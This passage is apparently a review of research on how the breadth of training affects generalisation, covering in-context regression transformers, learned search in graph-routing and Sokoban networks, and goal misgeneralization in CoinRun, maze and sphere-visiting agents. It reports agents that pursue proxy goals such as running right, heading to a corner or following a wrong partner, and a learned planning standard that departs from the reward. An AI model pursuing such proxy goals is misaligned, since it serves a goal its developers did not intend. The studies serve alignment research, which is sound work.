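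### How far apart the tasks are

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks but always drew them from the same bell curve, so their tasks pointed in all directions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the directions. Each of their tasks had ten weights whose squares add up to 1, so it is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. Training tasks came from a cap, the set of all points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. On a globe with the North Pole as the fixed pole, a 90° cap would be the northern hemisphere, a 120° cap would reach 30° south of the equator, and a 180° cap would cover everything. The task at the South Pole has the same weights as the task at the North Pole, with every sign reversed.

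The researchers trained 12 transformers, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Every prompt contained up to 50 examples of a new task from the cap. They then tested each network on narrow bands of tasks at different distances from the pole. Networks trained with φ below about 120° did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse outside it. Networks trained with φ above about 120° did about equally well everywhere, including on the opposite side of the sphere, where they had never trained. When the outputs were noisy, this change occurred at about 135°.

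The caps differ in size more than their angles do, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. A 15° cap contains less than a millionth of all possible tasks, a 90° cap contains half, a 105° cap about 78 per cent and a 120° cap about 94 per cent. So in this experiment a network could train on a range containing more than three-quarters of all tasks and still not learn a method that worked equally well on the rest. The share covered doesn't seem to determine when networks switch to such a method, however, because the switch also came near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere.

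As in the earlier experiments, the networks generalised by falling short of the best solution for their training distribution. The ideal estimator for a 120° cap never guesses weights outside the cap. For the task at the opposite pole, its closest possible guess is 60° away, which gives an average squared error of 1, no better than always predicting zero. The trained networks did much better on that task. Even networks trained on caps of about 45° and up, well before the switch, had some success outside the cap.

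### Number and spread

Each of these 12 networks trained on about 7.4 million different tasks (58,000 steps of 128 prompts each). That is more than 200 times the number at which the base model of Raventós and colleagues had switched to a general method. The networks with narrow caps still remained specialised because their tasks were too similar. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but it shows that the number of training tasks and their spread are different kinds of breadth.

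Goddard and colleagues then varied cap size and the number of tasks together. They trained another 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 cap sizes and 10 task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted a network as successful if its error was less than 1% of the largest possible error. The networks fell into three groups.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
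|---|---|---|
| Too few | Failure | Failure |
| Enough, but from a narrow cap | Success | Failure |
| Enough, and from a wide cap | Success | Success |

A few tasks scattered over a wide cap leave large gaps, so networks trained on them did poorly even inside the cap. The boundary between networks that succeeded at the opposite pole and those that failed was diagonal, so the necessary spread depended on the number of tasks.

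This experimentally supports the complaint about N in the 2019 formula, that counting tasks is of little use unless one also knows how different the required policies are. It also favours narrow training as a precaution, because a developer could use millions of examples of closely related tasks to make a system reliable within its range without necessarily pushing it towards a fully general method. However, a network in the middle row of the table passes every test on new tasks from its own range, so those tests can't be used to detect that it will fail elsewhere.

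The angle at which the switch occurs depends on the task. It stayed at 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers, but moved to about 135° when the task was to sort inputs into two classes. When a small neural network generated the outputs, the switch came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers chose that network's weights. When they instead spread the tasks over the whole sphere and confined the inputs to a cap, a less clear-cut switch appeared at about 105°, so training on a wide range of tasks doesn't remove the need for a wide range of inputs.

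### What the specialised network does better

A narrowly trained network can do better than a general method on tasks within its training range. Goddard and colleagues compared their transformers with ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting weights to examples. When the prompt contained few examples, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° made smaller errors than least squares on tasks from their own cap. Networks trained on caps wider than the switch point performed much like least squares.

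The narrow network's advantage comes from what it learned about its tasks in training. Least squares needs ten noise-free examples to determine ten weights, and with fewer, many sets of weights fit equally well. For a 15° cap, guessing the weights at the pole keeps the average squared error below 0.07 without any examples, compared with 1 for predicting zero. A network with a 45° cap did something similar early in training, when it used only the part of each input along the direction of the pole. It took the other directions into account later.

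This advantage doesn't last as the prompt gets longer. With many examples, the network trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares even inside its cap. Narrow training is therefore most useful when a system has to act on little information and its operators can be confident that the task is familiar. If they are wrong, the same built-in assumptions that help on familiar tasks cause errors.

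### Other ways for training to be too narrow or too wide

A method that works for weights in every direction may still fail when the weights are larger than those in training. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on caps of at least 45° also coped with weights smaller than any in training. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested larger ones. They trained transformers on straight lines, y = a + bx, with a, b and x all between −1 and 1, then tested them on lines with larger values of a and b. They repeated the experiment with wider training ranges. Least squares solves all of these tasks exactly. The table gives the transformers' average squared errors.

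| Range of a, b and x in training | Test with a and b up to 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

Moderate widening made the networks far more robust but less accurate on the original tasks, where the error rose about a thousandfold with the range of −5 to 5. The widest range led to huge errors even though it included every test. Naim and colleagues caution that it also made the training outputs much larger, so they don't treat this result as a limit of the architecture. The size of the errors supports their caution. A squared error of 2,218 means that predictions were typically off by about 47, which is small compared with that network's training outputs, typically around 3,300 in size, but makes the predictions worthless on lines with a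 and b below 1. With the same amount of training, the network had learned to be roughly right about large numbers instead of accurate on small ones.

These failures also cast doubt on whether the transformers learned a standard regression method. If every output in a prompt doubles, least squares doubles its prediction, but the transformers' predictions grew too slowly when Naim and colleagues scaled up the outputs. One reason is a step near the end of the network that limits how large a prediction can be, but networks trained without that step failed similarly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also found transformers brittle on unfamiliar outputs, compared with an ordinary program that solves the same problem by gradient descent. The networks above Goddard's switch learned a "general method" only in the sense that it is general across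 directions.

Longer prompts can't make up for some gaps in training. If the last five of ten weights are zero in every training task, a network can learn to ignore the last five inputs, which leads to errors when those weights aren't zero. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves, for a simplified transformer, that if all training tasks lie in one restricted set of directions, the error on a new task depends on its angle to that set, even with unlimited examples in the prompt. Training on several such sets can allow the network to generalise beyond them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and reports experiments with GPT-2-style transformers that agree with its theory. Adding one new kind of variation to the training tasks may therefore help a developer more than adding many more tasks of the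 old kind.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer whose training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Adding training tasks reduces the error if the test tasks vary in the same directions, but can increase it if they vary mainly in directions in which the training tasks varied little. The paper derives a measure of this mismatch from its theory and tests it on an ordinary two-layer transformer, where it ranked the errors on different test distributions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

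In the simplified model, training on a distribution that differs from the deployment distribution often works better than training on an exact copy of it. When training tasks were scarce, the model did better if they were more concentrated in the main directions than the tasks it would face in use. It learned a few important directions well instead of many poorly. Too much concentration made the results worse, because training then left out variation that mattered in use. The advantage of concentrating the tasks shrank as the number of training tasks grew.

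## Graph and puzzle solvers and the conditions that produce search

The regression networks had no actions to choose, so they can't show whether narrow training prevents learned search, or whether a network that searches copes better with unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have come closer to answering both questions by studying networks that find routes through graphs and agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. In both cases they looked inside the trained network for the procedure it used, because good heuristics can look like search from behaviour alone.

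### Finding a route through a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs, which were sets of points joined by one-way links that never formed a loop. The network received the links in random order, together with a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a route to the goal.

The researchers measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps the network must search. Suppose A links to B and E. B leads through C to the goal, D, while E leads only to F, a dead end. The right route takes three steps, but following both branches for two steps is enough to rule out E, so the lookahead is 2. If the wrong branch ran for four steps, the network would have to follow the right one all the way to D, and the lookahead would be 3. Lookahead is therefore the length of the route to the goal or of the longest wrong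 branch, whichever is shorter.

Saparov and colleagues trained the same six-layer network separately on three kinds of graph, with up to 41 points per graph and 883 million examples of each kind. For the "naive" graphs, they placed links more or less at random. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and higher values are exponentially rarer. The network trained on them did badly at higher lookaheads, even at values such as 5 that had come up in training. "Star" graphs have chains of equal length running outwards from the start, with the goal at the end of one of them. Training on star graphs gave reasonable but unreliable results on other kinds of graph. For the "balanced" graphs, they made every lookahead equally common and removed the patterns that would let a shortcut work. Only the network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

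The naive training used as many examples as the balanced training but covered a narrow range of lookaheads. That range seems to have mattered more than the number of examples, much as the spread of tasks did in the regression experiments. On an easy random graph, a network could often guess right by, say, choosing the neighbour with the most outgoing links. Heuristics like that achieve most of the available score, so training does little to replace them.

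This is some support for narrow training as a way to avoid search, but the network that relied on shortcuts also failed on the harder graphs. A developer who noticed those failures would naturally add more hard cases and remove the misleading patterns, and in this experiment those changes produced a network that searches.

### What the graph network learned

To find the procedure, Saparov and colleagues altered the network's attention weights one at a time. These weights control how much information each part of the input receives from each other part. The researchers recorded which alterations changed the answer and worked out what information was flowing where those weights applied. They did this for 2,000 graphs.

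The network stores a record for each point of other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges records for all points at once. In a chain from A to E, A's record at first contains only B, and C's contains only D. After one merge, A's record also contains C, and C's also contains E. Merging those two records shows that A leads to E. The reach of a record can double with every layer. This procedure accounted for almost all of the examples in the well-trained networks, and the method didn't find it in an untrained network. The researchers allow that the trained networks may also use other heuristics.

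If the first layer records direct neighbours, six layers of doubling could cover 32 steps. Yet a network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 managed lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing higher. Saparov and colleagues explain that the network often failed to merge the largest records available. Training did not require this, because the network had more layers than it needed for the lookaheads it was trained on.

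Larger graphs were harder to learn even when they were in the training data. With eight layers and 14 attempts at each size, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger didn't consistently help. Letting them write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled as the graphs grew. In terms of the 2019 argument about when search is worthwhile, a larger graph should make search more valuable, since there are more routes for heuristics to get wrong, but it also made search harder to learn. This is at least one case that supports the critics who expected searchers to become harder to build as their surroundings became more complex.

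Another limit of the graph network as an example of learned search is that its goal comes from the question. The network works out where each option leads and picks one that leads to that goal, but it stores no goal of its own that could turn out to be the wrong one.

### An agent that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a board onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each, without giving them the game's rules or a planning procedure. The network consists mainly of grids that match the board, which it updates several times before each move. The best agent solved 99 per cent of new levels of the same kind. It also solved about 5 per cent more of a harder set of levels when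 made to wait a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it was using the time to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of this design. They guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, whether and in which direction a box will later be pushed off it, and whether and from where the agent will later step onto it. They trained probes, very simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict both facts. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually trace a route from each box to a target.

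The arrows change before the agent moves. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few updates, the plan had switched to a longer route. In other levels, the agent initially planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the plan for one of them. Bush and colleagues compare this to searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

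A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe supplies a pattern of activity that stands for an answer such as "down" or "never". The researchers added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

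| Route altered | Success, depending on the layer | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

These results make it unlikely that the arrows are a by-product. During the first 50 million steps of training, the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point when the probes could decode its plans well.

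### Plans and search

Researchers who studied the same kind of agent changed their conclusion about whether it searches or only has plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. The researchers confirmed that the agent had plans and that the plans drove its behaviour. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, and its plans improved faster while it did so. But they found no sign that it held rival plans and compared their value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in their sense.

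A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found more of the mechanism. Particular parts of the network store a route as high activity along its squares. One set of weights extends routes one square at a time, from boxes and from targets. Where a route hits a wall, the activity turns negative, and the same weights carry the negative values back along the squares until the route disappears. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and they present it as an answer to whether such systems exist.

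The mechanism generates options, rejects bad ones and chooses among the rest, so it meets the definition of learned search, though it would be too strong to call it a general planner.

The agent's standard for choosing also differs slightly from the training reward. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so it ought to prefer short routes. But the stored activity does not measure length. The agent takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is usually a short one. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They call the mismatch benign, and in Sokoban it is, but it shows that training can produce a standard that nearly always agrees with the reward without being the same as it.

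All of this came from training on a single game, which is narrow if you count tasks. But the game's 900,000 levels differ in their walls, boxes and targets, so a fixed list of moves that solves one is useless in the next. One game can therefore be varied enough to make planning worthwhile. These experiments don't test Hubinger and colleagues' more extreme possibility, that training on a single maze might produce search merely because search is a shorter program.

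### How the planning holds up on altered levels

Bush and colleagues tested their agent on several kinds of level that were absent from its training. Some had five or six boxes. In others, a wall appeared partway through and blocked the planned route, or a wall vanished and opened a better one. The agent still formed plans that linked boxes to targets, and it revised them when the walls changed. It formed plans even on boards where the agent itself was missing and no move could have any effect, although some of these plans later faded for reasons the researchers could not explain. These are selected examples on handmade levels, so they show that planning can survive such changes but not how often it does.

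Guez and colleagues tested their agents on levels with seven boxes instead of four. Their main agent's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent, while a smaller version's fell by 18.5 per cent. This difference is not clear evidence that planning helps, because Taufeeque and colleagues found plans in the smaller design as well. A fair test would need a comparison agent that plays equally well on ordinary levels without planning, and nobody has built one.

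The agent did worse on larger boards. The last part of the network accepts only boards of the size used in training, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simpler readout and tested the agent on levels made by other people. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the original size, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both directions. On simple zig-zag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 squares across and none from 16 upwards, however much time it had to compute. In a later study, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent then solved a level 40 squares across. The method for extending routes was general enough for larger boards, but without this change the signal died out over distances longer than training had required.

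The graph network's search failed similarly at a lookahead of 14. In both cases, search worked on new arrangements of familiar pieces but failed when the problem became much longer. These capability failures provide little evidence about goal misgeneralization, because the targets are marked on every Sokoban board and the goal is named in every graph problem, so the networks had no misleading proxy to follow.

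Results from programs with built-in planners also suggest that search alone is not enough for strong generalization. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns to predict how a game will develop and searches through those predictions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) found that planning helped MuZero most during learning and was not enough by itself for it to generalize well. *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models* reports better results on new game levels from combining planning with varied training levels and extra training of the program's internal model of the game. A likely reason is that searching through wrong predictions can lead to a bad move.

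### The dispute over whether training selects for search

The 2022 essay that challenged the argument from simplicity gives a reason to expect cases like these to be unusual. In a network of fixed size, perhaps 50 steps deep, generating and scoring options uses steps and memory that could be used for better heuristics.

Some readers objected that this is a false choice, because a network could learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search far more efficiently. The essay's author agreed that search is a matter of degree, but would not call a network very search-like if it made a few improvements to a starting point that something else had already made nearly right.

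Much of the remaining disagreement was about what "search" means. The essay counts a process as search if it evaluates many candidates and returns the best. One critic uses the word for any method that can take a problem from a broad class and return a good solution. The critic argued that people solving hard problems are certainly searching, even though they spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and examine few complete solutions. The author replied that this definition would cover any optimization method, including the fixed textbook procedure for solving a set of equations.

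Another reader disagreed on substance, doubting that a bundle of heuristics could invent a steam engine without a long process of trial and error. The author cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, as a very strong player that probably does not weigh many possibilities before it acts, and attributed human success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual search.

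The experiments partly support the essay's prediction. The network trained on naive graphs fits it, since heuristics were good enough for most of its training and it never became a reliable searcher. But on the balanced graphs, the six-layer network learned to search despite its fixed depth. It avoided the computation needed to try routes one after another by extending the records of all points at once. The Sokoban agent similarly extends several routes in parallel. Whether search takes too much computation for a fixed-size network therefore depends on the kind of search, and a network can learn kinds that need less computation than the ones programmers usually write.

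Both networks are also small and specialized. Neither could adopt an arbitrary objective, as the critic's broad definition would require. The results on route-finding and box-pushing therefore don't settle the part of the dispute that matters most for safety, which is whether gradient descent produces that more general ability, and under what conditions.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

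The most direct test of narrow training would be to train Sokoban agents on different numbers of levels, or on levels that vary in different respects, and then use probes to read their plans. In 2019, Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels, training agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000. With 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate differed by 6.5 percentage points between training levels and new ones, compared with 33.5 points for the smaller network. With 1,000, the agents solved a smaller share even of their training levels, perhaps because a large collection contains more easy levels from which an agent can work up to hard ones. But the researchers counted solved levels and did not look for plans, so an agent trained on 1,000 levels might plan poorly or not plan at all.

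Bush and colleagues leave the question open. They found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and they suggest that others study the roles of the network's design and the workings of the environment. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the levels and measured planning directly. *Looped Actor* (2026), which studies networks that repeat their computation before acting, uses the full set of 900,000 Sokoban levels. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) found planning-like behaviour in agents that forage in randomly generated arenas, but they compared agents and network designs, not amounts of variety.

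*Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varies the training data of a language model, though it tests a skill that planning needs rather than planning itself. The researchers trained a small model on the rules of artificial worlds, such as when an action is allowed and what it changes. When they raised the number of action types from 5 to 20 without adding training, the model's accuracy at predicting the next state fell from 98.7 to 47.7 per cent, even on identical questions about the five original actions. Drawing the training examples from 1,600 source situations instead of 50 raised accuracy at identifying allowed actions from 39.0 to 61.8 per cent.

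A planner has to predict the effects of its actions, so these two kinds of variety could affect learned search differently. More situations with the same rules would make those effects easier to learn. More kinds of action would make them harder to learn, which might delay or prevent search, at least until training increased to match.

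## Game agents that learn the wrong goal in CoinRun and mazes

Unlike Sokoban, the simple running and jumping game CoinRun gives agents a misleading proxy to follow. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have not practised. The agent starts at the far left, and the only source of reward is a single coin at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between ends the attempt.

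A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like, with different lengths, heights and obstacles. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads for that end gets the same reward as one that heads for the coin.

### When the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

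An agent like this still collects many coins, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies in its path. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see the coin. Their agents missed somewhat less often, so seeing the coin may have made a small difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training method, and its agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

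In another *CoinRun* replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random between running right and jumping right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any pursuit of the coin. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

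Finding out which proxy an agent has learned takes a special test, because "move right" and "reach the end wall" also lead to the same behavior in ordinary levels. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained has two outputs, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates the reward still to come and helps train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent acting on the critic's estimate would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies in the same training run.

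These failures do not require learned search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned search. A rule like "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" might account for most of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. As with the lunar lander that steers into a red crater, preventing search would not necessarily have prevented the failure.

### Varying where the goal is

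Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, covers the same experiments. One reader commented there that the 2 per cent share reduced misgeneralization by about a factor of three, and that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. The reader suggested that a few random coins may be enough to train an agent out of simply running right, but not enough for it to become good at anything more complicated.

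Shah and colleagues moved the coin more often, but not as far. They placed it at random within the last part of the level, at intervals of a tenth of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. That stretch has only three possible positions, at 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the way along, so presumably about a third of the training coins were still at the very end.

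A similar change was less effective in a maze game where the agent must reach a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, which they enlarged in stages from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

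One possible explanation is that placing cheese near the corner barely distinguishes an agent that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner. An agent can head for the corner, look for cheese once it gets close, and lose very little reward in training, but this habit is useless when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. By the same reasoning, coins near the end of a CoinRun level should also have been a weak correction, yet they were enough for Shah and colleagues' agents. Unlike the maze agents, those agents had a memory, and they trained on about a thousand times as many levels, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

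Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5×5 block in the corner. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, and the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the fork.

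The researchers also found 11 channels in the network whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. Changing one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network often sent the agent towards a spot they chose. The agent had therefore learned something of both the intended goal and the proxy, and the maze's layout influenced which one it followed. A test on a handful of mazes could easily have missed the proxy.

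### Three regimes

These results fit the two necessary conditions that Langosco and colleagues give for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to build robust skills, and a proxy must fit the training data. These conditions are not sufficient, because an agent might still learn the intended goal. The researchers expect it to learn the proxy instead if the proxy is simpler to learn or provides more frequent signs of progress.

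For CoinRun, these conditions imply three regimes:

- **Few levels.** The agent can do well by memorising moves. It then fails in new levels because the moves no longer fit, which is a capability failure.
- **Many levels, with the coin always at the end.** Memorising moves no longer works, so the agent has to learn to handle obstacles in general. Running to the end still earns full reward, so nothing in training corrects that proxy.
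- **Many levels, with the coin in different places.** The agent still needs general skill, but running to the end now misses some coins. Training therefore favours going to the coin.

Cobbe and colleagues measured the change from memorised moves to general skill, keeping the coin at the end of every level. The table shows the share of levels their agents solved using the larger of the study's two main networks.

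| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |

The change is gradual, and even agents trained on 100 levels solved two-thirds of new ones. The number of levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game where agents saw only their immediate surroundings, those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 per cent of them but only 87 per cent of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

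Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues also found direct evidence of the change from pursuing the proxy to pursuing the coin. But both teams used at least 100,000 training levels, more than enough for agents to become skilled. Nobody seems to have moved the coin for agents trained on 100 or 500 levels, so we can only infer when capability failure gives way to goal misgeneralization. That transition probably comes early and gradually. An agent that can finish 80 per cent of new levels with the coin at the end can presumably also reach the end of most levels where the coin is somewhere else. It would then get stuck on some levels and reach the end of others without collecting the coin.

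Langosco and colleagues tried their proposed formal test on a 20×20 grid. It gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a route to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7 per cent for a route that wandered at random until it met a memorised path. But the researchers had generated these routes themselves to imitate the two kinds of failure. The result shows that the test can tell the two kinds apart, but it doesn't show that training on few levels produces the second.

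A fourth combination, few levels with the coin in different places, also seems to be untested. An agent could memorise where the coin is in each of 100 levels, just as it memorises the obstacles. Varying the coin's position would then do little to improve its behaviour in new levels until there were enough levels to make memorising impractical.

### Different failures from different changes

The type of failure depends on what changes after training as well as on how varied the training was. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues explain that changing the contrast of a CoinRun agent's input image leads to a capability failure, whereas moving the coin leads to goal misgeneralization.

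Shah and colleagues demonstrated both failures in one agent from DeepMind. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner around obstacles, collecting one penalty after another. It did much worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its rewards.

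An agent can pursue the wrong goal when only the frequencies of familiar objects change. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, agents collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what they were already carrying.

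An agent can also cause the change itself. In a game by Shah and colleagues, agents earn rewards for apples and lose points when monsters catch them. They can pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. Keeping the game's rules and map the same would not have limited the first agent to situations like those in training, because its success in destroying the monsters created one it had rarely or never met.

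### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

In all of these tests, the agent could have pursued the intended goal. Another way to study narrow training is to remove the familiar goal and see what the agent does instead. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to pursue the colour and not the shape.

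Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this task and proposed a different explanation. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line through either channel. When the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the selection of training mazes.

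Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained even a hundred agents could easily have missed this.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested preferences much more systematically. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, in a maze that changed every episode. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, and trained more agents with a decoy in the maze, for a total of 298. The tests used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Each of the 276 possible pairs of objects made one test environment, and every agent played 100 episodes in each one.

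The researchers wanted to know whether an agent's choices formed a consistent ranking. They gave each object a score, separately for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depended only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of cases, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects they had never seen.

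The preferences also depended on the agents' training history. Agents trained on two goals in succession still preferred features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. Brown and Young built a model that predicts preferences from training history, using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, compared with 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the most recent goal.

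These agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem, so there seems to be no simple rule for which feature agents will follow. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about random seeds, retraining might have changed some of the preferences. But one small model could hardly have fitted so many agents this well if their preferences had been mostly due to chance.

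### Whether narrow agents merely break down

Brown and Young's results suggest that developers can't rely on narrow training to cause capability failures, where an agent stops being effective outside its training distribution. Their agents had extremely narrow goals but made largely consistent choices in unfamiliar situations. Their training was narrow only in its goals. They had learned to navigate because the maze changed every episode, and they could use that skill to reach other objects.

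However, narrower training goals seem to have left agents with fewer things to pursue by mistake. The agents did not pursue most of the objects, and often let the time run out without reaching either object in a pair. Agents whose training goals had included more colours and shapes pursued more objects. It is also debatable whether the agents' choices were mistakes, because there was often no right answer. For an agent trained on one object, 253 of the 276 pairs didn't contain that object.

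The hope is most plausible for agents whose training is narrow in everything that builds skill, but such agents are not very useful. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels even with the coin in its usual place. Adding more levels while keeping the coin at the end improves the agent's skill without correcting its goal. Langosco and colleagues similarly consider their two conditions easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. This also gives some support to the earlier calculation with invented numbers, in which moderately varied training did the most harm.

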